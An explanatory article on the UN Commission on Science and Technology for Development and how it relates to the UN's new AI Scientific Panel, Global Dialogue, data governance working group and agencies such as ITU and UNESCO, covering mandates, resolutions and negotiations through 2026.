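# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development and the UN's AI governance bodies

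## What the Commission is and what it can do about AI

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a United Nations body in which 43 governments discuss how science and digital technology affect development. It meets for one week each year in Geneva and drafts resolutions for its parent body, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Artificial intelligence (AI) has come up in its meetings for years, and the Commission made it the main theme for 2025–2026. Since 2023, the UN has also created bodies solely for AI, chiefly a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance, and governments now disagree about which body should handle which issues.

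### Who can do what at the UN

The UN has no legislature. The Security Council can bind every member state, but almost all other UN bodies recommend, report or coordinate. Apart from Council decisions, a state almost always takes on new legal duties only by joining a treaty. Five kinds of UN body have a role in AI governance, and their powers differ considerably.

| Kind of body | Who sits in it | What it may do | Examples |
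|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental commission | Delegates of elected member states | Negotiate draft resolutions and send them to a higher body | The Commission |
| Secretariat office | UN staff who answer to the Secretary-General | Write reports, organise meetings, carry out what governments request | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) |
| Expert panel | Individuals who speak for themselves, not for governments | Assess evidence and publish findings | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
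| Specialized agency | Its own member states, under its own treaty and budget | Adopt standards and recommendations, sometimes treaties; run programmes | The International Telecommunication Union (ITU); UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture |
| Inter-agency group | Officials from UN agencies and offices | Coordinate plans; it has no authority over governments | The UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) |

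CSTD is a functional commission of ECOSOC, one of the UN's six main organs. ECOSOC has 54 members, and according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects 20 New Members to Economic and Social Council* (2025), the General Assembly elects 18 of them each year for three-year terms. Each of ECOSOC's functional commissions covers one subject, such as statistics, population, the status of women or narcotic drugs. Drug-control treaties let the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decide which substances fall under international control, but no treaty gives CSTD a comparable power over any technology. It can therefore act on AI only through study, discussion and recommendation.

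### Origins, members and staff

The Commission began as an intergovernmental committee on science and technology for development, which governments created at a 1979 UN conference on the subject in Vienna, according to UNCTAD's *About the CSTD*. In April 1992 the General Assembly, which was reorganising its economic bodies partly to reduce duplication among them, turned the committee into a commission of ECOSOC. The UN General Assembly's *Restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations* (1992) gave the Commission 53 members, a two-week meeting in New York every second year, and the task of sending ECOSOC reports containing "policy options and recommendations". ECOSOC confirmed the mandate that July in *Establishment of new subsidiary bodies of the Economic and Social Council* (1992).

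Most of the Commission's practical arrangements soon changed. It first met in New York in April 1993. Since July 1993, according to UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background*, it has met in Geneva, with the staff of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body there, as its secretariat. The meetings later became annual and were shortened to a week. Membership fell, then rose to the present 43 when ECOSOC added ten seats in 2006. Only the Commission's output has stayed the same since 1992, and it still consists of recommendations.

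UNCTAD staff serve as the Commission's secretariat. They prepare the background papers, organise the expert meetings between sessions and run technical projects afterwards. Much of what the delegates read is therefore written by staff who work on trade and development, which partly explains why the Commission's work on AI leans toward those subjects.

ECOSOC elects the members for four-year terms and divides the seats by region. The United Nations' *Election of members of the functional commissions* (2022) lists 11 seats for Africa, 9 for Asia and the Pacific, 5 for Eastern Europe, 8 for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 10 for Western Europe and other states. The 2026 members included the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, according to the United Nations' *Elección de miembros de las comisiones orgánicas del Consejo Económico y Social*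 (2025). Russia, a member in 2022, attended the 2026 session as an observer. Terms overlap, and 23 of the 43 seats came up for election on 8 April 2026. India, whose term was ending, was re-elected without a ballot, according to Telangana Today's *India elected to various subsidiary bodies at UN Economic and Social Council* (2026).

### Two mandates

ECOSOC calls the Commission the UN's focal point for science, technology and innovation for development. Under this original mandate, delegates may examine any scientific or technical question that bears on development, so the Commission needed no new authority to take up AI.

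The second mandate comes from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. It was meant to spread the benefits of information technology at a time when most people in developing countries had no Internet access. In Geneva, governments agreed on a plan of action with eleven "action lines", which are fields of work such as infrastructure, access to information, capacity-building, security, cultural diversity and the ethics of the information society. One or more UN agencies, known as facilitators, look after each line. The name WSIS now also covers the ongoing process of forums, reports and reviews that followed the summit.

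At the Tunis summit, governments asked ECOSOC to oversee the follow-up across the UN system and to review the Commission's mandate, agenda and composition for that purpose, according to an ECOSOC (2006) summary record. The General Assembly endorsed the request in resolution 60/252 of March 2006, which it adopted without a vote, according to a United Nations (2006) press account. In July, ECOSOC (2006) decided in resolution 2006/46 that the Commission would keep its science mandate and also review how far countries and agencies had carried out the summit's commitments, action line by action line, and advise ECOSOC on what to do next. Civil society and business could take part in the discussions, but only governments would decide, since "the intergovernmental nature of the Commission should be preserved". ECOSOC also recorded the understanding that the follow-up should not require any new operational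 bodies, whereas twenty years later the UN created new bodies for AI.

The WSIS mandate has also given the Commission harder political work, which it usually hands to working groups. Digital Watch, a digital-policy observatory, describes these groups in its profile *Commission on Science and Technology for Development*. In 2012, one group recommended improvements to the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on Internet policy. Two more, in 2013–2014 and 2016–2018, tried to settle how governments should cooperate on Internet policy but ended without agreed recommendations. Another, on data governance, is now under way.

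### What a resolution amounts to

The Commission negotiates a resolution on science, technology and innovation every year, but it can only recommend the text to ECOSOC. In April 2026 the vice-chairs from Gambia and Estonia led the informal talks, and on 24 April, the last day of the session, the Commission adopted the draft and recommended it.

Brazil accepted the draft with a reservation. According to the CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), its delegate objected to the words "voluntary" and "mutually agreed" as qualifiers of "transfer of technology" and reserved Brazil's position on three passages. The objection is part of a long-running dispute. Developing countries want richer ones to share technology as part of development policy, but "mutually agreed" terms require the technology's owner, usually a company in a rich country, to consent first. The reservation recorded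 Brazil's disagreement without blocking the text, and the phrase "mutually agreed terms" remains in all three passages of the final version.

ECOSOC adopted the draft without a vote on 21 July 2026, as resolution 2026/14. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, 2026), the Commission's chair, Zhang Xian of China, introduced the session's results by recorded video, and no delegation asked to speak or objected to the text. The Council adopted a companion text on WSIS in the same few minutes.

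ECOSOC's official text, *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2026), is not binding. In it, ECOSOC offers governments 24 recommendations "for consideration", encouraging them to take the Commission's findings into account and "to consider taking" steps that range from rural broadband to science education for girls. ECOSOC also only encourages the Commission and UNCTAD to act on the points addressed to them, 14 for the Commission and 4 for UNCTAD. The text provides no funding, and UNCTAD is to seek outside money if it wants to carry out more reviews of national innovation policy.

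Brazil objected largely because the wording lasts. ECOSOC closes the resolution by recommending that the next round of talks start from the present text, "retaining the equilibrium reached in previous years". A phrase that survives one round becomes the default for the next, and diplomats in other UN forums can quote it as language that governments have already accepted. The resolution also gives UNCTAD's staff a basis for their projects and puts subjects on other bodies' agendas. For instance, the Commission is to report to the General Assembly on its data governance group. ECOSOC can be much firmer when it directs the UN's own bodies. In 2006 it "decided" that the Commission would have ten more members and a new task.

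Resolution 2026/14 contains little about AI. In one introductory paragraph, ECOSOC welcomes the Commission's AI theme and stresses "ethical, safe and inclusive" development of the technology and respect for human rights law. The resolution mentions AI in passing in a few other places, but none of its 24 recommendations to governments refers to it by name.

### The Commission's own work on AI

For most of the time it has worked on AI, the Commission has treated it as one of several "frontier technologies", alongside big data, robotics, gene editing and the Internet of things. In 2018 the General Assembly asked it to consider how rapid technological change would affect the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The 2020 session dealt with AI, big data and robotics together, the 2021 session with blockchain, and the 2022 session with "Industry 4.0", the use of such technologies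 in manufacturing. As Digital Watch notes, AI featured prominently at the April 2025 session, where the Commission chose "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence" as its next priority theme.

A priority theme follows a yearly routine. The secretariat writes an issues paper, experts and delegates discuss it at a panel between sessions (for AI, on 17 November 2025), and the Secretary-General submits a report to the spring session. The report on AI is the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026; document E/CN.16/2026/2). Seventeen governments and nine UN entities contributed to it. The list of contributors includes China, Brazil, Japan and Russia, but not the United States.

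The Secretary-General's report is narrower than its title suggests. It covers how AI affects research and development and how policymakers in developing countries should respond. It follows a new product through four stages, from the first idea through research and development to the market. AI can speed up this process by collecting and sorting data and scientific literature, extracting patterns from data, proposing hypotheses for testing, and replacing costly experiments with simulations. The report also lists drawbacks, including poor or inaccessible data, models whose reasoning researchers cannot inspect, results that others cannot reproduce, leaks of private data, and young scientists who rely on AI and never learn to do the work themselves. It mostly describes AI as a tool that supports human researchers. Its claims about saved time rely on a survey of scientists from 2023, which is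 old for this field.

The policy half is more concrete. It describes "sandboxes" in Brazil and Kenya, where companies can test a new product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. In Türkiye, a public research council funds AI projects only if the applicant brings in both another company and a research laboratory. The eight recommendations for developing countries are to write a national AI strategy, use sandboxes, update intellectual property law, use AI in policymaking, fund research across disciplines, train people, adopt ethical frameworks and build good data sets. Six more, for the international community, mostly concern open science, open licences for AI data sets, training and the alignment of ethical guidelines. The Commission's own part would be roughly its current work of promoting cooperation on open science, supporting reviews of national policy and helping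 to train officials.

The report discusses severe risks from advanced AI in only one sentence, where the Secretary-General warns that AI may make it easier for non-experts to misuse advanced technologies, for example to create biological hazards, "posing significant risks to public health and global security". The conclusion lists scientific fraud, privacy and the deskilling of researchers as the concerns, and none of the fourteen recommendations deals with biological misuse. The closest is a general suggestion that governments develop tools to identify and measure AI-related risks. The report does not mention cyberattacks or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. A footnote cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but only as one of several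 documents that share principles such as transparency and inclusiveness.

A report on innovation policy can reasonably keep to that subject, but the Commission's mandate also covers risk. In resolution 2026/14, ECOSOC encourages the Commission to deepen understanding of the potential risks of emerging technologies and to help mitigate them, and a pandemic or a large cyberattack would certainly affect development. The gap is more likely due to who takes part. The ministers and deputy ministers at the 2026 session held portfolios such as higher education, communications and start-ups, and many of their countries are still trying to get access to AI.

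The debate on 20 April 2026 stayed on the same topics. The concept note, CSTD's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the Age of AI* (2026), lists protection against AI's "inherent risks" among the aims, but its discussion questions are about research, innovation policy, open science and capacity. Delegates also heard briefings on the UN's new AI bodies from the people setting them up. Zhang later told ECOSOC that participants had worried most about AI widening the gaps between and within countries, and that the Commission wanted AI governance tied closely to capacity-building and fair access to digital infrastructure.

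At the end of the week the Commission chose its theme for April 2027: "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship".

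## How AI went to new bodies and data governance to the Commission

Governing a technology through the UN takes at least three kinds of work: experts assess the evidence, governments discuss how to respond, and some body later checks whether governments kept their commitments. For AI, the General Assembly gave the assessment to a new Scientific Panel and the discussion to a new Global Dialogue. The Commission still reviews digital commitments under its WSIS mandate, and it now has its own discussion on data governance.

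| Job | Body | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence on AI | The Scientific Panel | One report a year, plus short briefs |
| Hold political discussion on AI governance | The Global Dialogue | A summary by its two co-chairs |
| Review how far governments and agencies have carried out digital commitments | The Commission, on behalf of ECOSOC | A yearly review and a draft resolution |
| Recommend approaches to data governance | The Commission's working group | A progress report to the General Assembly |

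The CSTD's review work concerns the AI bodies only indirectly. Both bodies come from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and the CSTD reaffirmed in its April 2026 draft on WSIS that it has a role in following up and reviewing the Compact. But the General Assembly will hold the main review, during the session that opens in September 2027.

### From the Advisory Body to the Compact

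In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of technologists and academics, the High-level Advisory Body, how the world should govern AI, as UN reporter Lennon recounts in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. The temporary body finished its work in 2024. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, named three gaps. Many countries had no part in international AI initiatives (representation), the initiatives did not fit together (coordination), and commitments often led to little action (implementation). According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the group proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all countries.

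The representation gap is the easiest to see. *UN AI Governance*, a guide from the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, points out that the G7, G20, OECD and Council of Europe frameworks each cover only a small group of states. The General Assembly includes all 193 UN members.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment and creates no treaty obligations. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the fourth of its five objectives concerns data governance and the fifth concerns AI governance. Governments decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue for AI and left the details to later talks. They asked the Commission, which already existed, to set up a working group on data governance.

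AI and data governance went to different bodies, probably in part because the Advisory Body had proposed new institutions for AI, while the Commission already had a digital mandate and a secretariat that works on the data economy.

Until the Compact, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had run a small office. Governments now asked for a permanent one to coordinate digital work across the UN. The General Assembly agreed on 24 December 2024, and the Envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 1 January 2025, according to an ODET press release (2025). The legal basis is resolution 79/258. One UN web page dates the resolution to 31 December, but a later General Assembly text cites its first part as "79/258 A of 24 December 2024".

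Governments approved less funding than the Secretary-General requested. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, from a civil society project on digital policy, quotes the Assembly's budget advisers, who wanted a full map of the UN's existing coordination mechanisms before the office grew. They recommended against all ten new posts the Secretary-General had proposed for the office, and the Assembly's budget committee followed their advice. The Secretary-General had requested $8.5 million to start work on the whole Pact, and the committee approved $2.9 million and seven posts, according to the research institute IISD.

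ODET advises the UN's leadership on technology, organises policy discussions, coordinates UN entities and supports the follow-up to the Compact. It has no authority over governments or over agencies such as ITU. Its influence on AI comes mostly from its staff, who help run both new bodies.

### Resolution 79/325

Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue from January to August 2025. The hardest question was what the Dialogue should produce, and each draft moved further from a formal text on AI that diplomats could later hold governments to. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the June draft proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced it with a negotiated declaration. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments "to agree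 on common understandings on priority areas", and the result will only feed into the Compact's review and later discussions.

The Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both bodies to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons, and neither body may make rules. The Secretary-General must staff them "within existing resources and mandates", but governments, companies and foundations may donate if the UN makes the contributions public. The resolution mentions neither the Commission nor UNCTAD.

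### The Scientific Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date.

An open call for Panel members in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 of the applicants, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026. According to UN Press' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for a recorded vote, which passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States called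 the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Under the resolution, one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

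The Panel's main product is an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may describe a risk and the evidence on possible remedies but may not tell governments which to adopt. Its members synthesise existing research. An early outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed letting them also initiate studies of gaps in countries' capacity, but the final resolution does not include this task. The members may also write thematic briefs, and the co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

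ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from ITU and UNESCO and can draw on other parts of the UN. According to the United Nations, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN approval. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel can therefore publish faster and more freely, but governments have committed themselves to less of what it writes.

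The Panel released a preliminary version of its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). The Secretary-General's report on AI for the Commission, from the same year, had hardly addressed this issue. The Panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

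### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and is open to all UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. Resolution 79/325 gives it seven subjects, which the organisers have grouped into four clusters: AI's opportunities and wider effects; gaps in access and capacity; safety and the compatibility of national rules; and human rights, transparency and human oversight. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. Global Partners Digital notes that this reduces the summary's political weight.

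Governments did not want to pay for another large conference, so the Assembly attached the Dialogue to existing ones. The 2026 meeting took place in Geneva alongside the AI for Good Global Summit, which ITU organises. The 2027 meeting will take place in New York alongside the multi-stakeholder forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. Despite its similar name, the forum is separate from the Commission and has its own co-chairs, who addressed the Commission by video in April 2026. The Assembly did not choose the Commission's session for either year.

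UNCTAD, the Commission's secretariat, is also not part of the Dialogue's joint secretariat, which consists of ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's Executive Office, according to Global Partners Digital. UNCTAD does co-organise the WSIS Forum, a yearly meeting on digital development that took place in the same week as the first Dialogue.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, led that first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IISD (2026), the Panel presented its preliminary findings, and Guterres named four priorities (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency). The next Dialogue matters more because its co-chairs must seek the "common understandings" that replaced the planned declaration. Shortly afterwards, the General Assembly may decide during the Compact's review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

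### The data governance working group

Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and profit from data. In paragraph 48 of the Compact, governments asked the Commission to set up a working group for "a comprehensive and inclusive multi-stakeholder dialogue" on the subject, "at all levels as relevant for development". The group is to report to the General Assembly by its eighty-first session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. In paragraph 49, governments said they would build on the outcome as they seek common understandings on data governance, but they did not promise to adopt it.

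The Commission's officers settled the working group's composition in March 2025, with 27 states and 27 non-state members. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists China, India, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States among the states. Of the non-state members, eight come from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from technical organisations. They include staff of Microsoft and Alibaba, and digital-rights advocates. ODET, ITU, UNESCO and about thirty other organisations are observers, and any other UN member state may attend as an observer.

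Companies and civil society are full members of the working group, which works by consensus. This is unusual for the Commission, where only governments decide. Governments regain control when the group's report goes to the Commission and then to the General Assembly.

The members divided the work into four tracks, which follow the four topics in paragraph 48. A government member and a non-government member jointly lead each track.

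- **Principles.** Which basic rules, such as consent, transparency or accountability, should apply to data everywhere? Tanzania leads this track with a member from Zalando, an online retailer.
- **Interoperability.** How can countries with different laws and technical systems still exchange and use data? Indonesia and a member from the Open Knowledge Foundation, an open-data organisation, lead the work.
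- **Sharing the benefits.** How should the people and countries that supply data gain from its use? The leaders are Brazil and a member from APCO, a consulting firm.
- **Data flows.** How can data cross borders safely? Ecuador leads with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton.

The tracks can conflict with one another. Contributors to the second track warned that making systems compatible might lower data-protection standards and strengthen companies that already dominate the market, according to Digital Watch. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, a civil society member, addressed this problem in *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development* (2026), arguing that the group needs to work across the four tracks.

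A more basic dispute, over whether the group should write principles at all, began at its first meeting in May 2025. According to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance's *Chair's Summary* (2025), the United States held that data governance belongs at the national level. It wanted the group to share information and build capacity, and it opposed reaffirming the Sustainable Development Goals in the group's work. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador, Austria and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on those goals and on equity. The Gambia and Gurumurthy went further, asking for explicit remedies for unequal power over data.

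The members also disagreed about how the report should treat issues on which they could not reach consensus. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted it to record the divergent views. The United States replied that even a summary of dissent should require consensus, which would have let any member keep an objection, or an opponent's proposal, out of the published record.

In July 2025 the group found a way around both problems. Its terms of reference cite paragraph 48, so nobody had to choose which phrases to repeat. The members will try to describe their differences by consensus. If they cannot, the Chair will add a note that sets out the views without calling either side a majority or a minority. Other members therefore cannot veto a record of the minority's dissent, but a reader of the final report might not learn whether an objection about universal principles, for example, came from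 one government or twenty.

The group's schedule has slipped. It had planned its sixth meeting for April 2026, before the Commission's session, but later set it for 18 and 19 June to discuss a first full draft of the report, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). UNCTAD scheduled a seventh meeting for September. The chair has also passed from Péter Major of Hungary to the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota. Zhang (2026) told ECOSOC in *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development* that the Commission will consider the group's report at its session of 19–23 April 2027 and then send it to the General Assembly's eighty-first session. That session ends about five months later, so a report that the Commission fails to settle in April could easily miss the deadline.

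### A hard case: training AI on another country's data

Suppose a company in one country trains a medical AI model on hospital records from another. The working group's subjects cover whether patients consented, whether the records could legally leave the country, and what the hospital receives in return. The Dialogue's subjects cover the resulting model, including whether it is safe and whether a doctor can overrule it.

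If patients withdraw their consent, the hospital can delete their records from its database, but the company may be unable to remove the information in those records from the model once it has been trained on them. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a data-policy network, makes this point in a brief for the working group. Training can store information in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and later versions of the model may inherit it. The network contrasts this with inference data, the questions and documents that users enter into a finished model, which a company can delete more easily if it has not used them for further training.

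A right to withdraw data therefore has little effect unless an AI rule also covers the model, for instance by requiring the company to retrain it or take it off the market. National law, which the United States prefers for data governance generally, solves only part of the problem. The hospital's country can forbid the export of records, but it may have little power over a model that a foreign company has already trained. The network adds that companies may move training to wherever data protection is weakest.

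The official texts also overlap on open data, which anyone may reuse. It falls under the Compact's data objective, but resolution 79/325 lists its development among the Dialogue's subjects. AI developers increasingly use open data from governments, so the Commission and the Dialogue could both reasonably discuss the terms of use.

The network still regards data governance as "foundational to, yet distinct from" AI governance and wants the working group to handle the data side of AI within its existing mandate. The network has an interest in that outcome because its representative, Claire Melamed, is one of the group's two vice-chairs. But in its own draft, as the network quotes it, the group also acknowledges "the need for coordinated governance approaches across both spheres". The division is good enough for deciding which meeting discusses which subject first, but not for writing rules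 on training data, because those would have to keep applying once the data is in the model.

### Contacts between the Commission and the AI bodies

Coordination so far has consisted mostly of briefings. On 20 April 2026, during the Commission's debate on AI, López and Tammsaar described their plans for the first Dialogue, according to the CSTD. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads ITU and helps coordinate the Dialogue's secretariat, also spoke. Gill presented the plans for the Panel, and the next day he reported on the Compact. The Commission welcomed the creation of both bodies in its draft resolution on WSIS but set up no regular channel to either.

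The United Nations' one-page programme *CSTD and Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists a second contact, a session of the same name from 9:00 to 12:00 on 8 July 2026 in Room VII of the Palais des Nations in Geneva, the morning after the first Dialogue ended. The programme includes no speakers, agenda or outcome, so it shows only that the UN scheduled the session. Two weeks later, when Zhang briefed ECOSOC on the Commission's April session, he mentioned the visit by the Dialogue's co-chairs but not a meeting with the Panel.

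## How the Commission works with ITU, UNESCO and UNGIS

The Commission has no regular channel to the new AI bodies, but the agencies responsible for the WSIS action lines, including ITU and UNESCO, report to it on their digital work. These agencies run many of the UN's AI programmes. Since December 2025, governments have asked for more of these reports and for more detail in them.

### Coordination and oversight

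UNGIS and the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI coordinate the work of UN agencies, while the Commission oversees the follow-up to WSIS on behalf of ECOSOC. To coordinate, agency officials compare plans, share information and try to avoid duplicating work, such as giving the same training course to the same ministry. No agency can give another orders. Governments oversee the agencies by asking what they have done, judging the answers and requesting changes.

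Oversight of ITU and UNESCO is mild because they answer to their own member states. ECOSOC can ask them for a report but cannot cut a programme. The Commission influences them mostly through publicity, since they have to explain their work in front of governments that also vote in their governing bodies.

At the Commission's April 2026 session, Portugal's delegate wanted the agencies to keep "interagency coordination" separate from "oversight and guidance", according to an automatic transcript published by UNGIS (2026). The separation matters because if a coordination group sets priorities, officials are making choices that governments never voted on. The delegate also thought that a UNGIS draft gave parts of the WSIS machinery a more central role than governments had agreed to.

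### What ITU and UNESCO do on AI

ITU's main tool is the technical standard, a shared specification that lets equipment and software from different makers work together. Standards are voluntary until a government writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract. In its submission to the Commission's consultation on AI, ITU (2025) counted more than 470 AI standards, published or in development. Its examples include standards for using AI to manage telephone networks, measuring AI's greenhouse gas emissions, and checking whether a video is authentic. None of them covers testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities.

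ITU also runs AI for Good, a programme it started in 2017 and now operates with more than 50 UN partners. Its yearly summit brings together companies, officials and researchers. In 2025 the summit and a parallel WSIS event in Geneva drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries. ITU also held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" for ministers there, a year before the UN's Global Dialogue met in the same city. ITU's mandate for this work comes from a resolution its member states adopted in Bucharest in 2022.

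UNESCO works on norms and national policy. In 2021, its member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which asks governments to protect human rights when they develop or use AI. To put it into practice, UNESCO helps governments examine their own laws, skills, research and infrastructure with a questionnaire called the Readiness Assessment Methodology. UNESCO (2025) reported to the Commission that more than 70 countries were using the questionnaire.

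The assessments found that developers in Senegal had trained farming tools only on data from French-speaking cities, and the tools worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. They also found that Chile's ministries had trouble sharing data with one another, and that 17% of Kenya's rural population had Internet access, compared with 44% in the cities. Much of the money for this work comes from Japan, the European Commission and a private foundation rather than UNESCO's regular budget, so the future of the assessments depends partly on donors.

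Before the Commission's expert panel of November 2025, its secretariat sent agencies seven questions, the last of which asked how the Commission could help. UNESCO answered in one sentence, suggesting that the Commission host policy discussions, support training and promote UNESCO's own recommendations on AI ethics and open science. ITU mostly listed its programmes and explained how AI fits into six of the WSIS action lines. Both agencies treated the Commission as a place to publicise their work, and neither asked it for direction. UNESCO also sought support for standards that its own members had already adopted.

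### UNGIS

UN agencies set up UNGIS in 2006 to coordinate their work on the WSIS commitments. It belongs to the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN organisations meet. UNGIS has 31 members and 20 observers, according to slides it showed the Commission (UNGIS, 2026). The chair rotates every year, and ITU provides the permanent secretariat. In April 2026 UNCTAD held the chair, with ITU, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia as vice-chairs.

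UNCTAD therefore spoke for UNGIS before the Commission, for which it also provides the secretariat. This makes it easy to pass papers between UNGIS and the Commission, but it also means governments rely on the agencies for much of the information they need to oversee those agencies.

UNGIS has no authority over its members and no programme budget to distribute among them, but it has gained formal standing. In July 2025 UNGIS (2025) asked governments to recognise it as a coordination mechanism for the whole UN system. They did so that December, at the end of the twenty-year review of WSIS. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 80/173, calls UNGIS the UN's inter-agency mechanism for "policy coherence and programme coordination on digital matters" and invites it to include more UN entities.

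The same resolution gave UNGIS its most important current task, a joint road map for WSIS and the Global Digital Compact. In July 2025, ECOSOC had proposed that the road map "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture. CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* recounts that this wording changed during the negotiations, so that UNGIS was to "strengthen coherence" between the two. Integration would have brought the follow-up to the Compact, including its chapter on AI, into the system that the Commission reviews, whereas coherence only requires two separate processes to fit together. The CSTD report on the April 2026 session still describes the road map as a way to integrate the Compact into WSIS.

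### The groups that coordinate AI work

The UN has a separate group for coordinating its work on AI, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The High-Level Committee on Programmes, a committee of senior UN officials, created it in October 2020. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, the group has more than 50 member entities, and ITU and UNESCO jointly run its secretariat. The group wrote ethical principles for the UN's use of AI. It also prepared the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which examines the UN's institutional models and the existing international norms that apply to AI.

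UNGIS reports to the Commission, but the Working Group's formal links are mainly with the new AI bodies. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to draw on the Working Group's expertise when supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

A third group, the Working Group on Digital Technologies, looks after the Compact as a whole. ITU and ODET co-chair it. ITU, ODET and UNESCO lead its subgroup on AI, which regularly holds joint meetings with the Inter-Agency Working Group. In April 2026, Switzerland and Austria urged closer cooperation between the Working Group on Digital Technologies and UNGIS.

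ITU has a leading role in all three groups, and it coordinated the secretariat of the first Global Dialogue with UNESCO. This overlap in staff may help coordination more than any road map, because the same officials hear about most of the plans. It also gives ITU, which has its own programmes to promote, a large say in how the UN describes its work on AI.

### The reporting lines

ECOSOC adopted the Commission's April 2026 WSIS text as resolution 2026/13 on 21 July. Seven of the 77 paragraphs in ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation* (2026) largely determine how the Commission deals with the agencies and the AI bodies.

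Paragraph 60 confirms the Commission's role in reviewing WSIS and the Compact, though its role for the Compact is only advisory. Under resolution 80/173, the Commission will contribute to the General Assembly's review alongside the Internet Governance Forum and the action-line facilitators.

In paragraph 55, ECOSOC welcomes the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue but does not ask either of them to report to the Commission.

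In paragraph 63, ECOSOC recalls that UNGIS has a rotating chair and an ITU secretariat, and that the Assembly invited it to become more efficient and admit more members. ECOSOC asks UNGIS to inform the Commission in 2027 about its progress.

Under paragraphs 67 and 68, each action-line facilitator must prepare a road map linking its action line to the Sustainable Development Goals and the Compact, and present the results to the Commission in 2027. Facilitators must also brief the Commission on their work before every annual session. ECOSOC went further than the Assembly on the road maps. The Assembly asked for "potential targets" in resolution 80/173, but ECOSOC called for "measurable targets" in paragraph 67, even though that paragraph is presented as only recalling the Assembly's request. A facilitator that does not want to commit to numerical targets can still cite the Assembly's weaker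 wording.

In paragraph 54, ECOSOC "takes note" of the joint road map that UNGIS presented in April, a phrase that in UN usage implies neither approval nor criticism. In paragraph 69, it asks for an updated version every year, with an analysis of opportunities and challenges, detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets.

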